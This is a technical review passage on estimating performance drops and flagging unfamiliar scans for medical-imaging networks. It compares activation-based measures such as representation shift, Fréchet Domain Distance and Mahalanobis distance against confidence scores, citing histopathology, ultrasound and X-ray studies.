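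An internal pattern can help predict a network's OOD behavior without causing it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers on an artificial classification task. The networks followed different rules on OOD data, and their attention patterns on ID data helped to predict which rule a network would follow. Networks whose attention reflected the hierarchical structure of the input tended to apply a hierarchical rule, even when ablation, which disables part of a network to see what depends on it, indicated that the rule did not rely on those patterns.

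One explanation may be that the same training tends to produce both the pattern and the rule. The pattern would then be a good predictor of the rule in other networks trained the same way, but a new training method could produce one without the other. The same risk applies to dependency depth bias. A developer who changes the pretraining or the architecture would need to check again, on labelled data from other hospitals, that the measure still ranks networks correctly.

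## Estimating the performance drop at a new hospital

A hospital that receives a trained network needs to know how much less accurate the network will be on the hospital's own images, most of which have no verified diagnosis. Most activation measures estimate this drop by comparing the network's activations on a batch of these images with its activations on a batch from the training hospital, on the assumption that a larger difference means a larger drop in accuracy.

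### How representation shift works

Stacke, Eilertsen and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Domain Shift for Deep Learning in Histopathology*, proposed a measure called representation shift. They run both batches through the same network, choose a layer and average each filter's activations over all positions in the image. Each filter then has two lists of numbers, one per hospital. The Wasserstein distance between the lists is the smallest average amount by which the numbers in one list would have to move to match the other. For two lists of $M$ numbers, sort both in ascending order and average the differences:

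$$W_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left|a_{(i)j}-b_{(i)j}\right|.$$

Here $a_{(i)j}$ is the $i$-th smallest activation of filter $j$ at the training hospital and $b_{(i)j}$ is the $i$-th smallest at the new one. Representation shift is the average over all $N$ filters in the layer:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}W_j.$$

Suppose a layer has two filters and each hospital supplies three images. The first filter has activations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 at the training hospital and 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0 at the new one. The differences are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, so the distance is their average, 0.3. The second filter has activations of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 at the training hospital and 1.0, 1.3 and 1.4 at the new one, which gives a distance of about 0.03. The representation shift is the average of the two distances, about 0.17.

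The distance also captures changes that leave the average activation the same. Activations of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 have the same mean as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, but the distance between the two lists is 0.07. Even two batches from the same hospital rarely match exactly, so the distance for a new hospital means little unless it is compared with the distance between two batches from the old one.

Representation shift depends on the network as well as the images. If a new scanner changes only the colours, the shift should be small in a network that has learned to ignore colour and large in one that relies on it. Comparing the images directly would give the same result for both networks.

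### Tests on tumour slides

Stacke and colleagues trained small networks to recognise tumour in patches of lymph node slides from five medical centres. All the training images came from one scanner, which three of the centres used. The other two centres each used a different scanner. Networks trained on unaltered images averaged about 88% accuracy on the familiar scanner and 66% on the other two. Random colour changes during training reduced the drop in accuracy from about 22 percentage points to 5.

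They plotted accuracy against representation shift in the last convolutional layer and found a "clear negative correlation", but gave no coefficient. Networks trained on unaltered images had large shifts, while colour changes and two methods of making the slides look more alike greatly reduced the shift.

These plots combine networks trained in different ways. They show that representation shift can distinguish a network trained without precautions from one trained with them, but a hospital has a single network and needs to know how well it will perform on particular images. Each training method was tested on only two new scanners. Each scanner came from a single centre, so an apparent scanner effect could be due to how that centre prepared its tissue.

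It also matters whether a measure predicts accuracy or the drop in accuracy. One of the methods for making slides look alike used CycleGAN, a network that redraws images in the style of another collection. Networks trained this way averaged 81% accuracy on the new scanners, and those trained with random colour changes averaged 82%. But the CycleGAN group had started from 93% and the other group from 87%, so the CycleGAN group's drop was more than twice as large. A measure that correctly predicted similar accuracy for both groups would be wrong if it were used to predict the drop.

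Stacke, Eilertsen and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Domain Shift for Deep Learning in Histopathology*, addressed some of these problems by testing more datasets, networks and kinds of shift. They report that their measure correlated highly with the drop in performance and did better than existing measures of data shift and uncertainty. They also computed a separate shift for each layer and compared the Wasserstein distance with two alternatives. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, write that the strength of the correlation depended on the layer, network, dataset and distance. A hospital without labels can't check which layer works best for its network, so someone has to choose the layer beforehand, using sites where the drop is known.

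*WUDA* (2022) defines a version of the measure for segmentation networks, which outline objects, on the expectation that a larger shift will again go with less accurate outlines.

### Correcting for the scale of the activations

Representation shift has no upper limit and depends on the scale of the activations. *Rethinking U-net Skip Connections for Biomedical Image Segmentation* considers this an important shortcoming. In the example above, making the second filter's activations 10 times larger raises its distance from 0.03 to 0.33 and the representation shift from 0.17 to 0.32, even though this need not change any prediction.

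Even within a single network, filters with large activations dominate the average whether or not they matter for the diagnosis. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) describes the same problem for a related distance computed over several layers, where the first layer can dominate because its inputs are larger. The paper corrects for this by using training data statistics to put all features on a common scale.

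The equivalent correction here is to divide each filter's distance by the standard deviation of its activations at the training hospital, so that multiplying a filter by 10 no longer changes the result. Both filters in the example have a standard deviation of 0.16, so the distances become 1.8 and 0.2. Their average is 1.0, which means the new images have moved the activations by about one standard deviation on average.

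*Rethinking U-net Skip Connections* recommends the Hellinger distance instead. It sorts the activations into bins and compares the share in each bin at the training hospital, $p_b$, with the share at the new one, $q_b$:

$$H = \sqrt{1-\sum_b\sqrt{p_b\,q_b}}.$$

If a filter's activations are split evenly between two bins at the training hospital and 80–20 at the new one, $H$ is 0.23. The maximum is 1, which makes layers of different sizes easier to compare. But $H$ reaches 1 as soon as the activations from the two hospitals share no bins, so it has the same value whether the new activations are just outside their usual range or far outside it. If performance keeps falling as the shift grows, the Wasserstein distance should track the later part of the drop better than $H$ does.

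### Fréchet Domain Distance

Representation shift compares activations one filter at a time, so it can miss a change in how filters vary together. Suppose that at the training hospital, two filters both have an activation of 0 for half the images and both have an activation of 1 for the other half. At the new hospital, one filter is at 0 and the other at 1 for every image, but each filter is still at 0 for half the images. The representation shift is therefore zero. But if the network's output depends on the difference between the two filters, that output has changed for every image.

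Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting domain shift in multiple instance learning for digital pathology*, use the Fréchet distance, which takes the covariances into account. If the two batches have mean activations $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $C_1$ and $C_2$, the distance is

$$FD = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\text{tr}\left(C_1+C_2-2(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

The formula treats the activations as if they followed a multivariate normal distribution. For a single filter, it reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. In the two-filter example, the means are equal and the product of the covariance matrices is zero, so the distance is the sum of the four variances, $4\times 0.25=1$.

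Pocevičiūtė and colleagues applied this distance to networks that decide whether a lymph node slide contains breast cancer metastases. A slide is too large to process whole, so the network divides it into patches, computes activations for each patch and assigns it an attention score, which sets its weight in the diagnosis. Their measure, Fréchet Domain Distance (FDD), excludes patches that hardly affect the diagnosis. It averages the activations of the 64 patches with the highest attention scores in each slide, then computes the Fréchet distance between the two sets of slides.

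They trained ten networks on different parts of the Camelyon collection and tested them on 629 other Camelyon slides and on 302 slides from a hospital in another country. They also split the second set by type of lymph node and by type of tumour. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares the yes-or-no diagnoses with the true ones and is 1 when all are correct. The coefficient was 0.72 for ductal carcinoma, the common type, and 0.61 for lobular carcinoma, which is rarer and harder to diagnose.

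The table gives the Pearson correlation between each measure and the drop in the Matthews coefficient, with the average and standard deviation over the ten networks. Pearson correlation measures how closely the relationship between two quantities follows a straight line.

| Measure | What it compares | Average correlation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in confidence | Softmax output of one network | -0.29 | 0.46 |
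| Ensemble uncertainty | Average output of five networks | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Representation shift | Average over all patches | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Representation shift | Penultimate layer | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Representation shift | 64 patches with most attention | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Fréchet distance | Average over all patches | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Fréchet distance | Penultimate layer | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| FDD | 64 patches with most attention | 0.70 | 0.15 |

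The Fréchet distance had a higher correlation than representation shift on all three kinds of activations, by 0.08 to 0.14. Choosing patches by attention raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.56 for representation shift and from 0.49 to 0.70 for the Fréchet distance. Randomly chosen patches gave the worst results, so the gain comes from which patches the measure uses and not just from using fewer of them.

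The evidence is weaker than the use of ten networks might imply. Each correlation covers only five test sets, the full set of 302 slides and four subsets of it, and every slide belongs to at least two of them. Even with five independent points, a correlation would have to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. Averaging over ten networks reduces the effect of random variation in training, but all the slides come from one new hospital. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues also chose 64 patches after trying between 1 and 128 on the same test sets.

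Subset size may also have contributed to the correlation. Estimates of the Fréchet distance tend to be too large for small samples, and the two subsets with the largest drops were also the smallest, with 141 and 68 slides. Ranking the five sets by size alone, from smallest to largest, gives a rank correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6 with the drop. A fair comparison would draw the same number of slides from each subset.

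The networks did better on ductal carcinoma at the new hospital than on Camelyon. FDD is never negative, so it cannot indicate an improvement, and Pocevičiūtė and colleagues mention this as a possible difficulty in practice.

### A scanner difference unrelated to the loss

*Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) tested a different activation measure on networks that find dividing cells in breast cancer tissue. All 200 cases came from one hospital in the Netherlands, which prepared and stained the tissue in the same way. Four scanners digitised 50 cases each, and experts labelled the images from three of them. This design isolates the scanner's effect better than a comparison between hospitals.

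Networks tested on the scanner they had trained on had an average F1 score of 0.68. On another scanner, the average was 0.36. To measure the gap between scanners, Aubreville froze each network and trained a small classifier on its last hidden layer to tell images of the training scanner from images of the new one. If $\varepsilon$ is the classifier's average error, the gap is

$$\text{PAD}^* = 1-2\varepsilon.$$

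The measure is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 1 if it is always right. The average was 0.82, so the activations clearly differed between scanners. But the correlation with performance was only 0.04. Aubreville also describes this figure as the correlation with the drop in F1.

The gap could be misleading for individual pairs of scanners. Networks trained on images from the Hamamatsu XR had their smallest gap, 0.57, on images from the Hamamatsu S360, yet their F1 score there was 0.19. Networks trained on images from the Aperio CS2 had a larger gap on the same S360 images, 0.93, but a higher F1 score, 0.43.

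One reason is that the classifier can use any difference between the scanners, even a small one that is irrelevant to dividing cells. Once the classifier is nearly always right, a larger difference can't raise its score much. Representation shift keeps growing with the size of the difference, so Aubreville's result doesn't show that representation shift would have failed too. But it also gives irrelevant filters the same weight as relevant ones. Aubreville's result agrees with the blood-cell study, where the ease of identifying the scanner was also almost unrelated to the loss in performance.

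### Harmless and harmful shifts

A short calculation shows what a comparison of activations leaves out. Let $c(z)$ be the probability that the network is right about an image with activations $z$. This probability may differ between hospitals, because images with the same activations may have different diagnoses. The drop in accuracy is then

$$\text{drop} = \left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[c_{\text{old}}]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[c_{\text{old}}]\right)+\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[c_{\text{old}}-c_{\text{new}}],$$

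where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the images of one hospital. The part in brackets is the loss from receiving more images of the kinds that the network already found difficult. Labelled images from the old hospital and unlabelled ones from the new hospital are enough to estimate it, provided that the old hospital had similar images. The last term is the loss from being wrong more often about images with the same activations. Without labels or further assumptions, no measure computed from these activations can detect it.

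A distance between activations does not include $c$, so it can be large even when the drop is zero. Suppose a filter has an activation of 1 for women and 0 for men, and the network is equally accurate for both. If the share of women rises from 50% to 70%, the filter's Wasserstein distance is 0.2, but accuracy stays the same.

Accuracy can also fall substantially when activations barely change. Suppose that a network is right about 95% of patients without cataracts and 75% of patients with them, and that the share with cataracts rises from 10% to 60%. Accuracy falls from 93% to 83%. If a filter's activation is 0.40 without cataracts and 0.42 with them, its distance is only $0.5\times 0.02=0.01$, which is one-twentieth of the distance for the harmless change.

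This second example is a subgroup shift, in which a group already in the original data becomes more common. No single image is unusual, so methods that check one image at a time can't find the problem. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with handwritten digits and ODIN, a detector based on softmax confidence. When the network had never trained on the digit 5, ODIN separated fives from other digits with an AUROC of 0.96. When the network had trained on all ten digits and the new data consisted only of fives, the AUROC was 0.44, slightly worse than chance.

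Comparing whole batches of images can detect such a change. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) compares a classifier test with a kernel test. The classifier test trains a separate network to distinguish the original images from the new ones, then checks whether its outputs differ between the two groups on held-out images. The kernel test uses a neural network to measure how similar pairs of images are and raises an alarm if images are more alike within groups than between them.

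They applied both tests to retinal photographs from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease. A network that graded the disease on a five-point scale was right for 86.8% of all test images. The table gives the network's accuracy when the new batch contained only one subgroup, and the share of trials in which each test detected the change using 100 images. The accuracy figures and the classifier test results are for full-size images, while the kernel test used smaller ones.

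| New batch contains only | Grading accuracy | Classifier test | Kernel test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of the lowest accepted quality | 84.5% | 100% | 22% |
| Patients with other diseases | 84.3% | 100% | 80% |
| Women | 87.9% | 78% | 6% |

The classifier test detected the change to an all-female group in most trials, although the network was slightly more accurate for women. The kernel test detected lower image quality much less often than it detected other diseases, even though both reduced accuracy by about the same amount. In both cases, the detection rate was a poor guide to the harm. The classifier test detected the lower image quality in 99% of trials at the same reduced image size, so the smaller images don't explain the kernel test's low rate.

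Koch and colleagues trained a tumour classifier on lymph node image patches from five hospitals, then treated each hospital in turn as the only place of use. The classifier test reliably detected all five changes. The tumour classifier was 86.0% accurate overall and 75.9% accurate at the worst hospital, where an alarm would have been useful. But at three of the other hospitals its accuracy was between 88.9% and 92.6%, so the test would have raised alarms there even though accuracy had improved.

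A third test in the same study compared the softmax outputs of the diagnostic network. It was generally less reliable but did well when the new group had other diseases, which Koch and colleagues suggest may influence the predicted grades. The output test has the advantage of using the diagnostic network itself. The classifier test trains a new network, which may detect image differences that the diagnostic network does not respond to, so its success does not show that the diagnostic network's activations differ.

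### A clinical test on heart ultrasound

In *Domain Shift in Echocardiography*, Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues (2026) studied the performance drop across more sites than the slide studies did. They used six collections of heart ultrasound images and trained a U-Net on each of five to outline the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. They scored the outlines by Dice, a measure of overlap that is 1 for a perfect match. The networks scored between 0.89 and 0.93 on their own collections and between 0.51 and 0.93 on the others.

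Part of the performance drop came from how the images were framed. An ultrasound image is fan-shaped, and the collections differed in how much of the area around the fan they included. Cropping every image to the fan and resizing it raised one network's score on a new collection from 0.30 to 0.78, with no change in the anatomy or the scanner. A hospital that measures a large shift should therefore check how it prepares its images before concluding that the network is unsuitable.

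Elyasi and colleagues compared collections using three kinds of features: hand-designed image features, the internal features of a network trained to reconstruct images, and activations from the coarsest layer of the segmentation U-Nets. One of their five distances was the average Wasserstein distance over standardised features. Applied to U-Net activations, this is essentially representation shift with a correction for scale. The most informative distance differed between the three kinds of features, so a hospital can't assume a distance that works for image features will also work for activations.

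This part of the study covered only 15 pairs of collections, and Elyasi and colleagues call it exploratory. They also averaged the scores for the two directions of each pair, which hides large differences, and a hospital is only interested in one of the two networks. A network trained on CAMUS scored 0.51 on EchoNet-Dynamic, while a network trained on EchoNet-Dynamic scored 0.79 on CAMUS, so the average of 0.65 describes neither. Both scored about 0.93 on their own collections. A distance measure that gives the same value in both directions can't predict both results. Representation shift can in principle, because it would use the CAMUS network's activations for one direction and the EchoNet network's for the other.

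Elyasi and colleagues predicted the drop mainly from hand-designed image features, which provide a useful baseline for judging activation measures. They trained regression models to predict the drop in Dice for each image from features such as texture, framing and distance from the nearest training images, then tested the models on held-out combinations of training and target collections. The best model explained 61% of the variance in the drop, with an average error of 0.08. It did as well when the whole target collection was new, but explained only 48% when the training collection was new. Such a model, fitted on several networks, is therefore likely to work less well for a network trained on different data.

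Some of these features describe the position of the left ventricle, so computing them requires an outline of it. Without these features and those of the ultrasound fan, the best model still explained 48% of the variance on left-out combinations. These percentages are probably somewhat optimistic, since they are the best results from many sets of features and regression models tried on the same collections.

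As in the scanner studies, identifying an image's collection was much easier than predicting the performance drop. A linear classifier identified the collection from the image features with up to 97% balanced accuracy (the average of the per-collection accuracies). It still reached 95% after Elyasi and colleagues standardised brightness and contrast and removed the features of the ventricle and the fan.

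### Whether activations do better than confidence

A hospital can compare average confidence instead of activations. The difference in confidence is

$$\text{DoC} = \bar p_{\text{old}}-\bar p_{\text{new}},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average confidence over a batch. If it falls from 0.92 to 0.85, the estimated drop in accuracy is 0.07. Unlike a representation shift of 0.17, this number is already on the same scale as accuracy, and it becomes negative when the network is more confident on the new images. It is right only if confidence and accuracy fall by the same amount.

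Published comparisons disagree on whether distances between activations or differences in confidence better predict the drop. On the lymph node slides of Pocevičiūtė and colleagues, FDD had an average correlation of 0.70 with the drop, compared with -0.29 for the difference in confidence. But Dombrowski and colleagues describe a study by Guillory and others in which distances between activations often failed to predict changes in accuracy under natural shifts, and regression models based on the difference in confidence did significantly better.

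The two results may reflect how the networks make errors. Confidence predicts the performance drop well if a network becomes less certain as it becomes less accurate. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues suspect that their networks were overconfident, which would keep average confidence high despite errors. The correlation also varied widely (standard deviation 0.46) between networks trained on largely the same slides. Confidence was therefore unreliable on these slides, but results from only five overlapping test sets are weak evidence that activations are better in general.

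Thresholded confidence was also better than dimensionality at ranking the Camelyon17 networks. The circuit shift score uses connections as well as activations. Current evidence therefore doesn't support replacing confidence with an activation distance everywhere. Confidence takes almost no computation, so a hospital can record both confidence and an activation distance, then check on labelled sites which one tracks the performance drop for its own network.

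### Turning a distance into an estimated drop

Estimating the performance drop at a new hospital requires converting a distance between activations into an accuracy. AutoEval, a method by Deng and Zheng that Dombrowski and colleagues review, does this without labels from other sites. It creates many altered sets of labelled images from the original source, for example by changing the images' appearance, so the model's accuracy on each set is known. It then computes the Fréchet distance between the penultimate-layer activations of each altered set and those of the original images, and fits a line relating distance to accuracy.

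The same method would work with representation shift. Suppose one altered set has a shift of 0.05 and a performance drop of 0.01, and another has a shift of 0.25 and a drop of 0.09. The line through these points has a slope of 0.4, so the predicted drop at a hospital with a shift of 0.17 would be $0.01+0.4\times 0.12=0.058$.

The estimate depends on the altered images resembling the real change. If the developer changed only brightness, the line shows how much accuracy falls for a given shift caused by brightness. A new stain or a different mix of patients could cause the same shift with a much larger or smaller drop in accuracy. Deng and Zheng got better results from a small neural network that also receives the means and covariances of the activations, perhaps because these reflect the kind of change as well as its size. Dombrowski and colleagues note that AutoEval might not work for data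 with very unusual conditions or different classes.

Another method they review, by Press and others, combines activations with outputs. It briefly retrains the network to be more confident on the unlabelled images and counts how many predictions change. If the activations already form clear clusters, few predictions should change. If the clusters are poorly separated, which tends to go with low accuracy, many should. Each change counts in proportion to the network's original confidence:

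$$WF = \sum_i \mathbf{1}(\text{prediction } i \text{ changes})\,p_i.$$

If two predictions change, and their confidences were 0.9 and 0.6, the score is 1.5. This score also requires a conversion to accuracy, fitted on sets where the accuracy is known. It would miss a case in which the network confidently places images in the wrong cluster, since nothing would cause those predictions to change.

Reverse classification accuracy estimates segmentation performance without using activations. Valindria and others train a new model on a single image, using the network's predicted outline as if it were correct, and test it on reference images with expert outlines. If the predicted outline is good, the new model should do well on at least some of the reference images. A hospital can average the estimates for each image over the batch, but it has to fit a model for every image and have reference images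 that resemble the new ones.

A hospital that can obtain a few diagnoses can test the network more directly. Rabanser and others, whose work Dombrowski and colleagues also review, train a classifier to separate old images from new ones and ask experts to label only the images it most confidently identifies as new. If the diagnostic network is often wrong about these images, the shift is harmful. Because they are the most unusual images in the batch, the network's accuracy on them is not its accuracy for the whole hospital. To estimate that, the experts would have to label a random sample.

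## Flagging single scans by their distance from training activations

A doctor cannot tell which diagnoses to check from an estimate of a network's accuracy at a new hospital. The most common activation-based warning scores for single scans measure how far a scan's activations lie from those of the training images.

### Building a detector without retraining the network

The developer runs the training images through the finished network once, stores the activations from one layer, and computes their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A new scan with activations $z$ then gets the score

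$$D(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}.$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a scan's activations are from the training mean, relative to how much the training activations vary in each direction. Suppose the training activations have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in a perpendicular one. A scan 2 units from the mean has a Mahalanobis distance of 1 if it is displaced along the first direction and 4 if it is displaced along the second. Many papers report the squared distance, which ranks the scans in the same order.

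Because the Mahalanobis distance uses the covariance, it is also larger for unusual combinations of activations. If two units each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, a scan with activations of 1 and 1 has a distance of about 1.0. A scan with activations of 1 and -1 has a distance of about 4.5, even though each activation is ordinary on its own. Rescaling a unit's activations doesn't change the distance, which avoids the scale problem of raw magnitudes.

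For a classifier, developers usually compute a mean $\mu_c$ for each diagnosis $c$ and use the distance to the nearest one:

$$D(z)=\min_c\sqrt{(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)}.$$

Some versions use one covariance matrix for all diagnoses, and others fit one for each. When the training images have no labels, a single mean and covariance are used for all of them, as in Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*.

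The last step is to set a threshold. A developer can score held-out in-distribution scans and pick the value that 95% of them stay below. About 5% of in-distribution scans will then cause a false alarm. The threshold doesn't show how many unfamiliar or misread scans the detector will catch, because no such scans were used to set it.

Held-out scans are needed because the covariance can badly overfit the training scans. *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Woodland, Patel and colleagues, 2024) computed Mahalanobis distances from the coarsest layer of a network that outlines the liver in MRI scans. The 337 training scans had an average distance of 1,203. Test scans from another hospital averaged about 1.47 billion when the network's outline was good and 1.52 billion when it was poor.

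The likely cause is that 337 scans can vary in at most 336 directions, while the layer has many thousands of activations. In the other directions the estimated variance is close to zero, so dividing by it turns small differences into very large distances. Inverting the covariance matrix also took 2.6 hours, and the result filled 75.5 GB.

Woodland and colleagues therefore reduced the number of dimensions in the activations before computing distances. Principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions with the most variance, cut the time for the whole test set from 2.6 hours to about three seconds. Barkley and colleagues instead add a small constant $\lambda$ to the variance in every direction. With $\lambda=0.01$, a displacement of 0.1 in a direction with a variance of 0.0001 gives a distance of about 1 instead of 10.

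### Nearest neighbours and altered activations

The Mahalanobis distance works best when the training activations form a single oval cloud. Suppose half the training scans have an activation near -1 and the other half near 1, because they come from two hospitals. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 1. A new scan with an activation of 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the lowest possible, although no training scan has an activation near 0.

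A nearest-neighbour score avoids this by measuring the Euclidean distance from the new scan to its $k$-th closest training scan. In the example, that distance is about 1 for the new scan and almost 0 for a familiar one. The method assumes no particular shape for the cloud and needs no covariance matrix. But it requires storing the activations of all the training scans, and units with large activations dominate the distance unless the developer standardises the activations.

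Neither score helps if unfamiliar scans produce activations close to those of the training scans. *A comparative study of deep learning for cortical lesion MRI segmentation* plotted activations from the coarsest layer of a network that outlines brain lesions in multiple sclerosis. The training scans formed clusters that partly matched hospital and MRI scan type. Most OOD test scans lay near the centre of the first three principal components, close to the largest cluster.

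Other detectors alter the activations and then compute a confidence score from the result. ReAct caps unusually large activations, ASH removes most of the small ones, and RankFeat subtracts the strongest pattern shared across a layer's filters. ReAct and RankFeat are based on the idea that a few extreme activations often make a network overconfident on unfamiliar images, so suppressing them should lower its confidence more on those images than on familiar ones.

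Residual, a related score, ignores the directions in which training activations vary most and measures how far a new image's activations deviate in the remaining ones. Using PCA before the Mahalanobis distance does the opposite and keeps only the high-variance directions. Both choices can make sense, because low-variance directions are informative when estimated from thousands of images but mostly noise when estimated from a few hundred. ViM combines Residual with the network's raw output scores.

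The choice between detectors may matter less for large pretrained networks. Barkley and colleagues compared their label-free Mahalanobis score with a detector that trains a small diffusion model on the activations to judge whether an image's activations are typical of those nearby. Across 59 combinations of network and task, the better detector varied among weaker networks, but the two performed almost equally on the largest ones. All the tasks used ordinary images or text, so it is unclear whether the same holds for medical scans.

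### The best layer depends on what is unusual

Most detectors use the last hidden layer. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) tested this choice by computing a Mahalanobis distance after every operation in ResNet18 and VGG16. They trained both networks to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert chest X-rays, using only X-rays without tubes, pacemakers or other devices. The OOD X-rays showed pacemakers. In another test, they trained the networks only on men's X-rays and used women's X-rays as the OOD data.

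The table gives the AUROC for separating OOD films from familiar ones.

| OOD films | Network | Softmax confidence | Last hidden layer | Sum over layers | Sum without last layer | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemakers | ResNet18 | 0.584 | 0.571 | 0.645 | 0.714 | 0.751 |
| Pacemakers | VGG16 | 0.583 | 0.558 | 0.660 | 0.674 | 0.764 |
| Women | ResNet18 | 0.570 | 0.556 | 0.643 | 0.703 | 0.722 |
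| Women | VGG16 | 0.566 | 0.552 | 0.630 | 0.667 | 0.763 |

Distance in the last hidden layer performed slightly worse than softmax confidence in all four cases, and leaving that layer out of the sum always helped. Training fits this layer most closely to detecting fluid, so it may have lost most signs of a pacemaker or of the patient's sex.

The best layer for detection depended on what was being detected. In ResNet18, pacemakers were easiest to detect after operation 51 and scans of women after operation 44. Anthony and Kamnitsas also added artificial marks to scans, and found that grey squares were easiest to detect in early layers and white rings at a different depth. Weighting the layers to best detect one mark made detection of the other worse. A developer who tunes a detector on known abnormalities may therefore make it worse at detecting unknown ones.

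They propose running four detectors, each covering one section of the network, and flagging a scan if any of them raises an alarm. Within a section, they standardise each layer's distance using the training images before adding the distances, so that no layer dominates. With ResNet18, this gave a balanced accuracy of 71.4% for pacemakers and women's films together, compared with 68.1% for one weighted sum over the layers.

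The 71.4% is an upper bound, because the threshold search used the OOD films themselves. More detectors also mean more false alarms. If four independent detectors each flag 5% of familiar scans, together they flag about 19%, so each needs a stricter threshold.

### Choosing layers without OOD examples

The best layer in the table is known only in hindsight. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to choose layers using only ID images. They worked mainly with CLIP, a vision-language model that places images and written descriptions in a common space. The developer writes a description, called a prompt, for each familiar class. An image's score is the largest softmax probability computed from its similarities to the prompts, and a low score suggests that the image is OOD.

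These scores are computed from activations, but they measure similarity to text rather than distance from training images. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about which layers suit the Mahalanobis distance.

In their tests on photographs, a single intermediate layer rarely did better than the last one. The gain came from averaging the scores of several layers, with three to six usually working best. To choose the combination, Meza De la Jara and colleagues sort the average scores of ID images into bins and compute the entropy

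$$H=-\sum_b p_b\ln p_b,$$

where $p_b$ is the share of images in bin $b$. They select the combination with the lowest entropy, which is the one whose scores are most concentrated. If all the images fall into one bin, the entropy is 0, and if they are spread evenly over four bins, it is 1.39.

With ImageNet as the familiar data, this raised the average AUROC of one CLIP model from 0.908 to 0.935. When the threshold let 95% of familiar images pass, the share of OOD images that also passed fell from 42% to 31%. But on SUN, a collection of scenes, that share rose from 37% to 46%, and a larger CLIP model gained almost nothing on average. Meza De la Jara and colleagues report that choosing layers at random did about as well on average, although the results varied much more.

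Low entropy does not guarantee good detection. A layer that gave every image the same score would have an entropy of 0 but could not distinguish OOD images from ID images. The criterion only works if OOD images score differently from ID images, and testing this requires OOD images.

*Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to two medical vision-language models, UniMedCLIP and BioMedCLIP. With UniMedCLIP, early layers were best for microscope images of tissue and middle layers were best for brain MRI. As in the chest X-ray results, the best depth depended on the images.

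They also found that the number of bins matters when there are few images. On brain scans, with fewer than 1,000 ID images, changing only the number of bins lowered the AUROC by up to 19.3 percentage points. Too few bins can make different combinations look equally concentrated. With too many, most bins contain one image or none, so the entropy is nearly the same for every combination.

Rai and colleagues average the entropy over 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins. The table compares this average with using only the last layer and with the original method at its recommended 16 bins. The OOD images are harder to detect because they are closer to the in-distribution data.

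| Familiar images | Model | Last layer | 16 bins | Average over five bin counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | UniMedCLIP | 0.552 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Brain MRI | BioMedCLIP | 0.904 | 0.500 | 0.973 |
| Tissue | UniMedCLIP | 0.505 | 0.291 | 0.546 |
| Tissue | BioMedCLIP | 0.527 | 0.321 | 0.364 |

Averaging prevents a large loss on brain scans with BioMedCLIP. But the OOD images in the brain test were CT scans, which look very different from MRI, so a near-perfect score is less impressive. On tissue, where the OOD images included other types of cancer and other species, the best result was close to chance. With BioMedCLIP, both selection methods did worse than the last layer and scored OOD images as more familiar than ID images.

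### Unusual scans and wrong diagnoses

Finding unusual scans is useful to a doctor only if the network is more often wrong about them. Distance and confidence can flag different scans. Suppose a unit's activation averages -1 for healthy patients and 1 for patients with a disease, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups, and the network diagnoses the disease when the activation is above 0. A scan with an activation of 0.1 is only 1.8 standard deviations from the nearer average, but softmax confidence flags it because it is close to the decision boundary and its diagnosis is uncertain. The Mahalanobis distance flags a scan with an activation of 4 because it is 6 standard deviations from the nearer average, even though it is far from the decision boundary.

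In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) tested 16 scores on OOD detection and failure detection. They trained networks on skin images without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then tested them on images with these marks. The table gives the AUROC, with marked images as positives for OOD detection and wrong diagnoses as positives for failure detection.

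| Images and network | OOD detection, softmax | OOD detection, Mahalanobis | Failure detection, softmax | Failure detection, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet18 | 0.493 | 0.769 | 0.640 | 0.621 |
| Skin, VGG16 | 0.519 | 0.725 | 0.620 | 0.578 |
| Breast, ResNet18 | 0.558 | 0.771 | 0.663 | 0.527 |
| Breast, VGG16 | 0.524 | 0.725 | 0.624 | 0.522 |

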